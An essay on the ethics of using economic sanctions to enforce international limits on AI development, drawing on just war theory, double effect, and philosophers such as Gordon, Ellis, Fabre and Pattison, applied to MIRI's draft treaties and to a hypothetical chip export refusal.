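# The Ethics of Economic Sanctions as a Means of Enforcing Limits on AI

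## What sanctions are and which limits on AI they would enforce

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade or finance that a government or an international body imposes to change someone else's behavior. Governments turn to them when diplomacy has failed and force looks too destructive or too dangerous. In the past few years, several groups worried about advanced artificial intelligence have drafted international agreements to cap or halt its development, and sanctions are usually among the first penalties in those drafts. The moral record of sanctions is disputed, mainly because of the embargo on Iraq from 1990 to 2003, and philosophers and lawyers have argued ever since about when a government may use them and against whom. A sanction on a laboratory or a state that breaks a limit on AI raises the same questions. It ought to reach the people responsible, spare the rest of the population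 as far as possible, and do no more harm than its purpose can justify.

### The kinds of sanction

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions* defines economic sanctions as the withdrawal of customary trade or finance by a state or international organisation from a state, group, firm or person, in response to that party's political behaviour. The party that orders the withdrawal is the sender, and the party that loses the trade or finance is the target.

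A sanction legally binds the sender's own citizens and firms, not the target. It forbids them to deal with the target, so the first people it constrains are exporters and bank clerks at home. Because they face penalties for mistakes and usually lose little by turning a customer away, many banks and suppliers refuse even lawful business with a sanctioned country. This is called overcompliance, and it causes some of the harm that sanctions do to civilians.

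Scholars disagree about what counts as "political". The political scientist Robert Pape would call American penalties over human rights in China a sanction, and the same penalties over copyright a trade war. David Baldwin, who wrote one of the standard books on the subject, sees no clear distinction and counts both as sanctions. The disagreement has some bearing on AI because training a model is ordinarily a business activity. Once states forbid it to protect public safety, a response to a breach looks political on any ordinary reading. Withholding computer chips only to keep a country's own companies ahead is less clearly a sanction.

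Sanctions differ in breadth. Comprehensive sanctions ban nearly all trade and finance with a country, and in the 1990s they applied to Iraq, Haiti and former Yugoslav republics. Even these usually include a humanitarian exemption for food, medicine and relief. Sectoral sanctions cover one part of an economy, as the European Union's ban on seaborne Russian crude oil has done since December 2022. Targeted sanctions fall on named people, firms or goods, usually through asset freezes, travel bans and arms embargoes. Britain, for instance, regularly freezes the accounts of people and charities it suspects of financing terrorism. Secondary sanctions penalize third parties that keep dealing with the target. Under an American law signed at the end of 2011, a foreign bank that handled certain payments for Iran's central bank could lose access to the American financial system.

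Narrow sanctions can still do grave harm. The arms embargo during the break-up of Yugoslavia kept the Bosnian Muslims from buying weapons while Bosnian Serb forces were attacking them, and critics still blame the countries that imposed it.

### Pressure and denial

A sanction, broad or narrow, can work by pressure, which means imposing losses until the target changes its conduct. According to Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues, it succeeds when the target loses more by defying it than it thinks it would lose by complying. In 1967 the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung described how this is supposed to work against a whole country: hardship splits the leadership or turns the people against it, and the government gives way. He thought this simple version naive, since hardship often unites a country at first, and he warned that the harm needed to break that unity might be exceptionally severe.

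Denial withholds something that the prohibited activity needs. An arms embargo is a traditional example, and a refusal to sell AI chips would be a newer one. Denial can work without changing the target's mind or harming anyone outside the project, but it requires a bottleneck in supply. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few firms can make, which is why chips come up so often in this literature. Denial fails if the target can build a substitute, and it may even speed up that work. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that American licences then allowed them, while China tried to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent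 says*.

A freeze on a laboratory's bank accounts can both put pressure on its owners and deny the laboratory money for salaries and electricity. Baldwin adds that a government may also give in for reasons that have little to do with economics, because it dislikes being a pariah or sees the sanction as the last step before war.

### Discrimination, proportionality and double effect

Most writing on the ethics of sanctions uses the vocabulary of the ethics of war, though philosophers disagree about whether it should.

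Discrimination is the requirement to direct harm only at people who may rightly be targeted. In war, this roughly means distinguishing soldiers from civilians. For sanctions, a better distinction is between people who are liable and people who are not, where "liable" means responsible for a wrong in such a way that harm imposed to stop it does not wrong them. A director who orders a forbidden training run is a clear candidate for liability and a pharmacist in the same city is not, but a junior engineer in the director's laboratory is a harder case.

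Proportionality requires that the foreseeable harm of a measure, including unintended harm, not exceed its expected good. The expected good shrinks with the chance of failure, so if a sanction has a one-in-ten chance of stopping a project, only a tenth of the benefit counts, while nearly all of the harm does. People forget this when the danger is very large, as those who draft AI treaties believe it is.

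The doctrine of double effect holds that causing harm as a foreseen side effect may be permissible even when causing the same harm intentionally would not be. In the standard example, one pilot bombs an arms factory knowing that some people living nearby will die, and another bombs the residents to frighten their government. Even if both kill the same number of people, the first pilot would be glad to learn that the houses were empty, while the second would consider the mission a failure.

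The doctrine of double effect distinguishes harm used as a means from harm that is a side effect, and sanctions can cause either. On Galtung's account of pressure against a whole country, the suffering of ordinary people is what moves the government, so a country that relies on that suffering cannot call it a side effect. If a country withholds AI chips from a military laboratory and this also delays a hospital's purchase of the same chips, the harm to the hospital is a side effect. The sanction must still be proportionate, because the doctrine does not excuse side effects that far outweigh the aim.

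### The enforcement steps in two draft agreements

In this report, an AI limit is a binding rule that forbids or caps some AI development, such as training above a set amount of computation. Two closely related drafts describe in some detail how states would enforce such a limit.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. The book's website offers a model treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters say that they are not experts in international law and that their numbers are guesses. In November 2025, four members of MIRI's technical governance team published a reworked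 version with a long commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

Both drafts would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, or FLOP, the arithmetic steps used to measure a run's size. Developers would have to submit runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The cap is low enough that some models anyone can already download exceed it. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues cite, training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the cap and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about five times. Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

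For a suspected breach, the path from complaint to force runs through Article XI of the treaty draft and If Anyone Builds It's *Article XII*:

1. A state raises its concern. The accused state acknowledges it within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
2. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the agreement's Executive Council can gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and order an inspection.
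3. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, demand that the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the drafters call Protective Actions.
4. Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities.

Under Article XII, a state with credible evidence of ASI development may take Protective Actions on its own, but only as a last resort. Except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", it must first try trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The article does not rank these four, so a state need not wait for the Security Council before cutting off trade. Scher and colleagues keep the article almost word for word and also describe enforcement as starting with diplomacy and economic sanctions.

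The exception for emergencies may turn out to be wide. The Security Council first imposed sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, and the deal that lifted most of them came in 2015. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, a figure that Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses to work out how much notice a withdrawing state should give. Sanctions that take years to work have little chance of stopping such a project unless they start well before it does. Under the treaty draft's definitions, the parties would also presume that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so a company that exceeds the cap with a translation system would at first face the same escalating measures as a ministry that wants a weapon.

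Both drafts set conditions on the use of force. A Protective Action must be necessary and proportionate. The state that takes it must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, and the Council reviews it afterwards. As worded, though, these conditions apply to Protective Actions, and sanctions are among the earlier steps. Nothing in Articles XI or XII limits whom a sender may sanction, how broadly or for how long, and neither article exempts food and medicine. One clause does commit the parties to minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", but it seems to have been written with a raid in mind. The drafts may leave out conditions on sanctions because sanctions were thought too mild to need them, which is hard to assume after the harm they did in Iraq.

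The two proposals differ in who can call for sanctions. In the book's treaty, the Executive Council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and decides by simple majority with no veto. Scher and colleagues give the United States and China the first two seats and let other states join later. Inspections of suspected sites need consensus, so either country could refuse an inspection on its own territory and, in practice, could probably block a finding against itself.

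Scher and colleagues would also use sanctions to get countries to join. They expect most to do so willingly, but sanctions may apply to those that hold out "where stronger incentives prove necessary". These countries have trained nothing forbidden and have only declined to sign. The book's treaty would put similar pressure on them through the chip trade. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the treaty, and would need the treaty agency's authorisation to sell them any chip made on a 28-nanometre process or finer. These chips go into phones and cars as well as data centres, so the treaty could affect people in a state that stays out before anybody there had broken a rule, and it is not obvious what those people would be liable for.

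Scher and colleagues offer mixed precedents and are candid about one of them. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and got most sanctions lifted. North Korea left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, tested a bomb in 2006, came under Security Council sanctions and kept building nuclear weapons. Their note on Iraq covers the weapons inspections and the American and British bombing of 1998 but omits the embargo.

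Other technical work on AI agreements mostly leaves out sanctions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers how states could check each other's chips and training runs, but puts enforcement outside its scope. Finke finds that writers on the subject expect either ordinary sanctions and escalation to the Security Council, or a system in which states hold digital keys that can switch off each other's AI infrastructure. Planning for the less favourable case, without keys, he concludes that the great powers would face only minor material costs for violations and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If he is right, sanctions would hurt small and middle powers most, and these are the states least likely to build superintelligence first.

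### Limits in force in December 2026

As of December 2026, no international agreement caps the size of a training run or bans building superintelligence. Some national and regional laws, such as the EU's AI Act, impose duties on developers but let them decide how large their training runs are.

After a summit in late September, Washington and Beijing, the two governments that matter most, announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange to follow by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' wording, which differs mostly in that the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence". Neither government agreed to stop anything. Analysts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a way for the governments to notify each other of incidents,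 such as an AI agent breaking into computer systems, but did not expect talks on comprehensive governance.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (VOA) reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Even if the promise were firm, it would cover the use of AI in war but not its development. After the summit, Trump spoke of "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not at the cost of "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

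In the United States, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord with the White House at the end of September. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). On 3 December the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Because the accord is voluntary, a company that missed these dates would not be breaking the law. When the companies signed, the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

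The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips, but these restrictions don't enforce a limit on AI. On 16 November the Commerce Department extended them to chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent. Bessent gave the motive in the interview that Frudd quotes: "We must stay ahead." A future coalition that cut off chips to enforce a shared limit would have to persuade its targets that the purpose had changed, because they already know chip restrictions as a means of competition.

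### Four kinds of violator

A noncompliant developer is any firm, laboratory or state project that does AI work an AI limit forbids. These developers differ widely, so a sanction that suits one may be useless or unjust against another.

In a state project, the government runs or directs the forbidden work itself. Scher and Thiergart plan for this case, and Scher and colleagues name two versions of it, a country outside the agreement and a secret programme in a country that has signed. The officials responsible are often few and well protected, and the money comes from the treasury, so financial pressure affects everyone who depends on public funds. State projects are therefore the hardest of the four to sanction without harming people who aren't responsible, and North Korea's example suggests that sanctions may not stop a determined government.

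A firm sheltered by its state is a private developer that breaks the limit while its government declines to stop it. The government is also in breach if it has signed the treaty, since each party promises to prevent such work by anyone in its jurisdiction, but otherwise it has broken no promise. The firm usually has owners, foreign suppliers, customers and bank accounts that a sender can target without sanctioning the wider economy. How much sheltering the firm adds to the liability of the government or its citizens is a separate question.

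When a firm breaks the limit in a country that wants to enforce it, both drafts leave the matter mostly to domestic law. Each party sets up an agency that can penalise researchers and organisations for forbidden research. Sanctions on the country would make no sense, because they would punish a government for a crime it is trying to stop. A state can, however, freeze the assets of its own citizens and firms, as Britain does with suspected financiers of terrorism. Where the work crosses borders, Scher and colleagues hold every state responsible for its share. Their example is a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third.

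The last kind is a loose group working on openly released models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can copy. It may have no headquarters, almost no budget and members in a dozen countries. There is some precedent for sanctions on non-state groups, such as the ban on conflict diamonds from African rebel groups, but those rebels depended on selling one product, while a loose group depends on chips, and perhaps not many of them. The book's treaty treats any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, and caps it at 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s at their peak rate of 990 trillion operations a second would reach that cap in about 73 days, or in five months at half speed. A cluster just under that size could stay outside the monitored facilities.

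Better algorithms would shrink the requirement further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a job of 10^24 operations would become one of 10^23 in a little over two years. They want to restrict research on algorithms partly for this reason. Otherwise, they write, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

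## Choosing a moral standard for sanctions

Both draft agreements put conditions on military strikes but none on sanctions, so a state that wanted to sanction a noncompliant developer would have to look elsewhere for a moral standard. Philosophers have proposed several, and they disagree mostly about whether a sanction is more like an attack or more like a refusal to do business. Those who compare it to an attack think it needs the kind of justification that war needs, while those who compare it to a refusal think a weaker justification is enough.

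### Sanctions judged as acts of war

The UN Security Council approved sanctions only twice between 1945 and 1990, then against eleven countries in the next nine years. Many people saw sanctions as a mild alternative to force, and in 1990 peace activists were among those who wanted sanctions on Iraq instead of a war. Using the embargo on Haiti as his main case, Pierce (1996) argued in *Just War Principles and Economic Sanctions* that sanctions, like war, inflict physical harm on noncombatants, and that a small military operation is sometimes preferable.

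Pierce and the legal scholar Adam Winkler applied the traditional principles of just war to sanctions with few changes, and in their view a sanction that fails any one of them is wrong. The sender needs a just cause, which means stopping an actual or imminent attack, or a government's extreme abuse of its own people. It must be a legitimate authority, normally a government, and must sincerely intend to achieve that cause. It must have tried milder measures or have good reason to think they would fail. It needs a reasonable chance of success, and the harm must be proportionate. It must also discriminate between legitimate targets and civilians. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they treat the people who planned or carry out the objectionable policy as the equivalent of soldiers, and everyone else as civilians.

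Comprehensive sanctions fail on discrimination. The philosopher Joy Gordon makes the case in *Economic Sanctions, Just War Doctrine, and the "Fearful Spectacle of the Civilian Dead"* (1999), by comparing them to a siege:

1. A state at war must not direct harm at people who pose no threat.
2. A besieging army cuts off a whole town's food and fuel. The garrison eats first, so the young, the old and the sick are the first to die.
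3. A comprehensive sanction cuts off a whole country in the same way, with laws and trading partners in place of an army.
4. A comprehensive sanction therefore directs harm at people who pose no threat.

Gordon compares sanctions to sieges. Sanctioned countries usually keep some trade, but she replies that besieged towns had smugglers too. Even if the comparison fails, she argues, a state that only wants to enforce international law or human rights has less excuse for hurting civilians than a state at war, which can sometimes plead that its survival is at stake. This argument is weaker against sanctions that enforce an AI limit, because a government that believed the warnings about superintelligence would also plead survival.

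Her companion essay, *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy* (1999), adds two more arguments to the one about discrimination. The first is Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person as a mere means, which a sender violates when it relies on the suffering of innocent people to persuade their government. The second is utilitarian. A comprehensive sanction has to damage the economy to have any effect, which causes considerable human harm, and then it probably fails anyway. Hufbauer and his colleagues, in the largest study of the subject, counted about a third of sanctions as successful. Pape reviewed their 115 cases and credited the sanctions themselves with success in fewer than 5 percent. In Gordon's view, exemptions don't help much, because a sanction with enough of them to prevent mass unemployment becomes a partial embargo.

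The argument from utility can't support a general ban, since it depends on the stakes. Gordon accepts that it would allow comprehensive sanctions if the hardship were smaller than the harm they were likely to prevent, though she doubts this happens often. The Kantian argument also has an exception that matters for AI. In *The Morality of Sanctions* (2015), the political theorist Pattison says Gordon does not apply it when the sender is trying to prevent the deaths of innocent people. He thinks this exception removes almost all of the argument's force, because proportionality would usually rule out harming innocents for any lesser purpose. A coalition enforcing an AI limit would say it was preventing deaths, so on Pattison's reading, Gordon's case against it would rest on the principle of discrimination.

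### Why double effect does not help

A sender might appeal to the doctrine of double effect to satisfy discrimination, saying that it intends only to change a policy and merely foresees the hardship. In the version Gordon quotes, the agent must aim directly at something other than the harm, must not will the harm as an end or a means, and must have a proportionately weighty reason for allowing it. She thinks comprehensive sanctions fail the first two requirements. A sanction on a whole economy fails if it leaves the economy undamaged, just as a raid on houses meant to frighten a government fails if the houses are empty. When such sanctions fail, commentators often complain that they weren't tight enough.

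She also argues that since the ancient sieges, rulers under economic strangulation have protected themselves and passed the hardship down to everyone else. A government that knows this, or ought to, cannot claim in good faith to expect a different result.

Her argument covers sanctions meant to pressure a government, so sanctions meant to deny it resources need a separate answer. Suppose a sender wrecks a country's economy only so that its army runs out of money. The sender neither wants civilians to suffer nor gains from their suffering. Most writers on sanctions use the version of double effect in Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, which also requires the agent to take positive steps to reduce the foreseen harm, even if this burdens the agent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a sender that wrecks an entire economy has taken no such steps, so it still fails Walzer's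 test. A narrower measure can pass. If a ban on AI chips held up a hospital's order, Walzer's condition would require the sender to help the hospital, for instance by paying for a licensing office that could clear the order in days.

George Lopez, a scholar of peace and sanctions, replied to Gordon in *More Ethical than Not* (1999). He took her claims as a useful critique of sanctions but not as grounds for rejecting them. He wrote that she may have defined success too narrowly, and that where sanctions had gone wrong, governments had designed them without imagination and run them badly. He also thought multilateral sanctions were more finely tuned by the late 1990s than a few years before.

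Gordon and Lopez disagree less than this exchange suggests. Lopez is right that Gordon's argument does not apply to every sanction, and she agrees, saying in a note that seizing individual leaders' foreign bank accounts raises none of the same ethical issues. But better design cannot answer her point about double effect while the sanction still needs the population's hardship to work. Better design also has not always delivered what Lopez hoped. *Political effectiveness, negative externalities, and the ethics of economic sanctions*, written for a later roundtable, finds that targeted sanctions also often fail, and that the damage falls mostly on opposition groups and marginalised people while the elite stays insulated. Early and Schulzke, who apply the just war conditions to targeted sanctions, doubt that many would meet them in practice.

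### A looser standard for peacetime

Drew Christiansen, a Jesuit priest, and Gerard Powers, whom Gordon later argued against at length, think that the principle of discrimination, which protects civilians in war, does not carry over to sanctions. They argue that this rule exists to stop a war from becoming total, whereas a government imposes peacetime sanctions to avoid war altogether. They add that sanctions work slowly, which leaves time to relieve the harm or negotiate. They compare war to the death penalty and sanctions to a court's seizure of someone's assets.

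In place of discrimination they distinguish basic rights from lesser rights and enjoyments. A sender may make daily life worse for innocent people for a time, even intentionally, in order to restore the more basic rights of others, so long as it does not endanger their survival or severely damage their health. A comprehensive sanction is permissible if it meets six conditions:

- It responds to a grave evil.
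- It forms part of a diplomatic effort to avoid war and reach a just settlement.
- It spares civilians grave and irreversible harm.
- The sender has tried less coercive means.
- The harm is proportionate to the good that the sanction is likely to achieve.
- A multilateral body imposes it.

Gordon attacks the comparison with seized assets. If a court takes $1,000 from a household with an income of $80,000 and $50,000 in stocks, the household is annoyed. If it takes the same sum from a family at the poverty line, the family may lose its heating for the winter, or the deposit it needed to leave a homeless shelter. A sanction that costs everyone a little therefore endangers the basic rights of the poorest first. Christiansen and Powers could correctly answer that such a sanction breaks their own rule about grave harm. But Gordon shows that the rule is much harder to meet than it looks, because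 a sender has to know how the poorest households are doing, not only the average one.

Elizabeth Ellis, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on sanctions, raises a different objection. She points out that sanctions on a population, if they work at all, don't work by people cutting back and waiting, as Christiansen and Powers picture. The sender wants people to protest until their government gives in, so it is in effect conscripting them to its cause. Under a repressive government, protesters can face prison or worse, even if their food and medicine were never in danger.

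Christiansen and Powers also suggest that a population may have consented to the sanctions, or may share responsibility for what its government does. In their example, South Africa under apartheid, much of the Black population supported the sanctions, and they argue that the white population shared responsibility for the policy. Gordon agrees that consent made a difference there but thinks it justifies little elsewhere, just as a boxer's consent to being hit doesn't excuse hitting people in the street. Some people will always have refused consent or opposed the policy, and children aren't responsible for it. The argument from responsibility would be especially weak for a country with a secret AI project, because its citizens could hardly have supported work they had never heard of.

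### Refusing to trade

Ellis thinks Christiansen and Powers were right to question the just war principles but should have dropped them altogether. She argues as follows:

1. The just war principles are strict because war consists of shooting, bombing and stabbing people, which everyone has a strong duty not to do.
2. A sanction consists of not trading, and there is no comparable duty to trade.
3. Principles designed for shooting and bombing could give the right answers about not trading only by luck.
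4. Philosophers should therefore stop using them to judge sanctions.

When she presents her work, people often tell her that sanctions need no justification because nobody has a duty to trade. She has never seen this view defended in print, so she builds the best argument for it that she can, without endorsing it. The argument is that owners have an absolute right to sell or withhold their goods for any reason, that a group of consenting owners has the same right, and that a country may therefore refuse to trade with whomever it likes.

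The argument needs the word "consenting" because real sanctions also bind exporters who want to sell. Most sanctions would violate those exporters' property rights if such rights were absolute, but they are not. Someone who owns the only water in a desert may not refuse to sell it to a person dying of thirst. Even an owner with no duty to sell may not turn a buyer away for being Black. Ellis's last counterexample is a village cut off by snow. One villager may perhaps refuse to sell food to an enemy, but if he persuades every other villager to refuse too, the enemy starves and all the villagers have done wrong. Like the village, the market for advanced AI chips has few sellers, so a handful of governments could agree to shut a buyer out completely, though that buyer would lose only chips.

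To show where the just war principles go wrong, Ellis works through three examples.

The first concerns a state that is considering whether to stop selling arms to a hostile neighbour that is building up its army. The neighbour could easily buy weapons elsewhere, so a ban has no reasonable chance of success, and under the just war principles the seller must go on supplying the army that threatens it. It could still stop for some other reason, such as a better price from another buyer. Ellis finds it absurd that a state may withhold weapons to make money but not to protect itself. She allows that a duty to trade with an enemy would not be absurd in some cases, such as when a country depends wholly on one supplier for food.

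The philosopher Noam Zohar offers a way to justify the ban even if it has no chance of success. He thinks a state should refuse such trade because a country that supplies weapons it suspects will be used for atrocities becomes an accomplice. On this view, refusing is a duty, and those who want to keep selling must justify doing so. The argument is harder to apply to goods that everybody needs. Armies need food and oil, so a strict duty not to help them could leave civilians hungry or freezing. Many people would also reject the idea that mere suspicion is enough to make a seller an accomplice.

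Ellis then turns to private boycotts. Only a legitimate authority may wage war, and if the same were true of sanctions, the individuals and companies that boycotted South African goods under apartheid would have acted wrongly. Someone suggested to her that the relevant authority might be the owner of the goods. That would make the boycotts legitimate, but then a government could never legitimately forbid its firms to trade when they wanted to, which is also implausible. She concludes that refusing to trade, unlike killing, doesn't need an authority to make it permissible. If she is right, a chip company doesn't need its government's authorization to refuse to supply a reckless laboratory.

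Ellis's example of preventive sanctions matters most for AI. International law and traditional just war theory forbid attacking a state to prevent an attack that is not imminent. The usual analogy is with self-defence: you may not shoot someone who has threatened to kill you until they are pointing a gun at you. But few people would say you must wait until then to refuse to sell them the gun. Ellis compares other sanctions to refusing to lend them money for the gun, stopping them from withdrawing their own money to buy it, or refusing to do any business with them, their friends and their family until they stop threatening you. She thinks that at least some of these are plainly acceptable even when no attack is imminent, though she does not say exactly where the line falls.

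A defender of the just war principles could try to amend them to allow for these cases. Mark Amstutz, who also writes in the just war tradition, already accepts causes for sanctions that would not justify war, and does not require a legitimate authority. Ellis replies that sanctions differ from war in many more ways, and that amending the principles one case at a time would miss some of them. Her reply seems too quick for proportionality and discrimination, which apply to harm whatever causes it. Her own example of the village shows that a group refusal is wrong when it kills someone who has nowhere else to turn, and the obvious explanation is that the harm is disproportionate and may fall on a person who has done nothing to deserve it. Her objection is much more convincing against the requirements of an imminent attack, a legitimate authority and a reasonable chance of success.

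She also gives readers no standard to use, which may be why some writers haven't followed her. Ladurner (2023), in *An Ethics of Sanctions?*, still starts from the just war conditions and the doctrine of double effect.

### A right to trade, and a fair share of the harm

*Economic statecraft* (Fabre 2018) starts from a right to trade, which Ellis does not rely on. Cécile Fabre, a philosopher at Oxford, holds that people have human rights to property and free exchange, and therefore a presumptive right to trade with one another, including across borders. A sanction interferes with willing trading partners, so it always needs a justification. But people can forfeit this right. A regime that uses the proceeds of trade to violate human rights has no valid complaint when others stop trading with it, and neither does a company that sells it oil or munitions. In Fabre's view, a company that sells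 such a regime luxury goods may still be benefiting from injustice, and may owe something to the victims.

A target that has forfeited its right not to be sanctioned cannot complain, but the sanction must also be likely to achieve its aims, including longer-term deterrence, and be proportionate for everyone it harms. Innocent people may have to bear some of the burden, because everyone has a duty to help those in severe need, but that duty does not require anyone to give up a flourishing life. A cleaner in an arms factory contributes to the wrong, but so little that a very large loss could be disproportionate.

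In *Secondary economic sanctions*, Fabre (2016) defends penalties on foreigners who trade with a regime that commits grievous abuses. Contrary to Christiansen and Powers, she also argues that a state does not always need multilateral authorisation.

Fabre admits that governments often lack the evidence to judge whether a sanction is proportionate. They might do wrongful harm by imposing it, or wrongly allow harm by holding back. She thinks the duty not to do harm is stronger, so a government in doubt should usually hold back, unless the sanction risks little harm and inaction risks a great deal. In practice she favours very limited measures against people who, on strong evidence, are contributing significantly to human rights violations.

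Christian Barry, reviewing *Economic Statecraft* for *Mind*, doubts that the line between doing and allowing is so clear here. If a government lets its companies buy oil from a brutal regime, it also recognises the regime's title to the oil and protects the sale in law. The government is then helping the regime, so not imposing sanctions also risks contributing to harm. Barry's point is at least as strong for a country that exports AI chips, because it supplies what the forbidden project needs.

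Barry also asks how deaths from sanctions compare with killings in war. Fabre accepts that they differ but says little about how much. Gordon doesn't think the difference matters much, and it may well not matter at all to someone who is starving.

Pattison cares more about results than about rights, and effectiveness is his main consideration. In *The Alternatives to War*, a 2018 interview with *Ethics & International Affairs*, he gives two basic tests for a sanction: whether imposing it is better than not imposing it, and whether it is better than any other measure. He isn't convinced that a sender always uses people as a means, or that intending hardship is enough to make it wrong when its reason is to stop serious abuses.

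Pattison also asks who bears the harm. If nobody acts against a massacre, the victims bear nearly all of it. He argues that sanctions are more likely than war to spread the harm fairly among innocent people who will suffer whatever anyone does. But he gives some weight to the difference between doing and allowing harm, so he would not shift the harm from one group to another in marginal cases.

Other philosophers set a stricter standard. Jeff McMahan thinks that when someone harms innocent people to prevent a greater evil, the harm must be substantially smaller than the harm prevented. David Rodin thinks intentional harm to innocents is almost never permissible. Their caution matters for AI because the predicted harm is so large. If a sanction only had to reduce total expected harm, the danger of extinction could justify almost any sanction that had a small chance of working.

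### One order for chips

Suppose a laboratory in a country outside the agreement orders a thousand H100 chips. It has never trained a model above the cap, and its directors say they have not decided what to do with the chips. The exporting country tells the manufacturer not to deliver. The manufacturer loses a sale and the laboratory's research slows down, but nobody goes hungry.

Refusing to sell chips to a laboratory satisfies Pierce and Winkler's principle of discrimination, since the burden falls on the laboratory and the seller. But it fails their requirement of a just cause, since there is no attack and none is imminent. Gordon's essay also suggests that the cause is inadequate, although she would not consider withholding chips a siege. She objected that by the late 1990s the sanctions on Iraq were based on its having the means to make chemical and biological weapons, which any country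 with a pharmaceutical industry has. Chips, too, can be a means to harm, and many harmless customers want them.

But the imminence rule makes little sense for a supplier. A thousand H100s would reach the cap of 10^24 operations in about twelve days at their peak rate, or in a little over three weeks at half that rate. A laboratory that close to a forbidden run already has the chips, so a government that waits until the danger is imminent can no longer refuse the sale. It might still have to decide whether to bomb the building that houses them.

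If an AI limit were in force, a laboratory in a member country that built a hidden cluster of this size would already have broken the law, whatever it meant to train. Sanctions against it would resemble the preventive sanctions that Margaret Doxey, who wrote a book on international sanctions, compares to police work against a known criminal conspiracy. But the laboratory in the example is in a country that has not signed the agreement. Those who treat sanctions as law enforcement usually say that legitimate authority requires consent and impartiality, and an exporting country with AI companies of its own would have trouble showing either.

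Christiansen and Powers would not worry about civilians in this case, but they require that a sanction respond to a grave evil and be imposed by a multilateral body. One country's refusal to sell would fail the second condition even if it did no harm. They wrote these conditions for embargoes on whole countries, and it would be odd to demand a coalition before one seller can turn down one buyer. The law generally doesn't require one either. *When Are Economic Sanctions Morally Justified?*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), notes that sanctions, unlike military aggression, are generally lawful without a Security Council mandate.

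For Ellis, refusing to sell the chips is close to refusing to sell the gun, although her gun buyer has made threats and the laboratory has made none. The laboratory is more like a customer who buys a good lathe and won't say what it is for. But it has no urgent need for the chips, and Ellis recognises no general duty to sell them, so her argument gives the exporter considerable freedom to refuse. Her example of the racist car seller suggests one limit. An exporter that refused every buyer of a certain nationality, whatever the buyer planned to train, would need a better reason than its right to choose customers.

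Fabre's framework is harder to apply, because she wrote mainly about regimes that are already violating human rights. The laboratory has done nothing to forfeit its right to trade, and there is no strong evidence against it. But withholding the chips does little harm, and supplying them might contribute to great harm. Her presumption against acting in doubt could be overridden here, but only if someone could show that the danger was real. If the exporter merely distrusts the directors, Fabre would probably let the sale go through.

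Pattison would ask whether the refusal works. If the laboratory can buy the chips elsewhere, or if the refusal mainly speeds up its country's efforts to make them, refusing may be a mistake even though it hurts almost nobody. He would also compare refusal with the alternatives. The exporter could offer to sell the chips on condition that they stay in a monitored facility. If the laboratory accepted, that might be safer than leaving it to find a supplier that sets no such condition.

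None of these standards gives the exporter a good reason to embargo the laboratory's entire country at this stage. The dispute over double effect and using people as means matters a great deal for an embargo, but not for withholding chips, which doesn't depend on anyone's suffering. Gordon's objection to pressuring a whole population still holds despite Ellis's criticism, because it rests on the sender's need for civilians to suffer and would hold even if refusing to trade were nothing like an attack.

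So it makes sense to hold pressure and denial to different standards. Pressure that works through ordinary people should meet the full requirement of discrimination. A sender that withholds a specialised good that a dangerous project needs should not have to wait for an imminent threat, but it should still keep the harm to others proportionate, take Walzer's positive steps to reduce that harm, and have evidence about the particular buyer. The evidence matters most when a country acts alone against a competitor, because it stands to gain by acting on its suspicions. The exporter could let inspectors from a country with no AI industry examine its reasons before it cancels the order.

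## What the embargo on Iraq did to civilians

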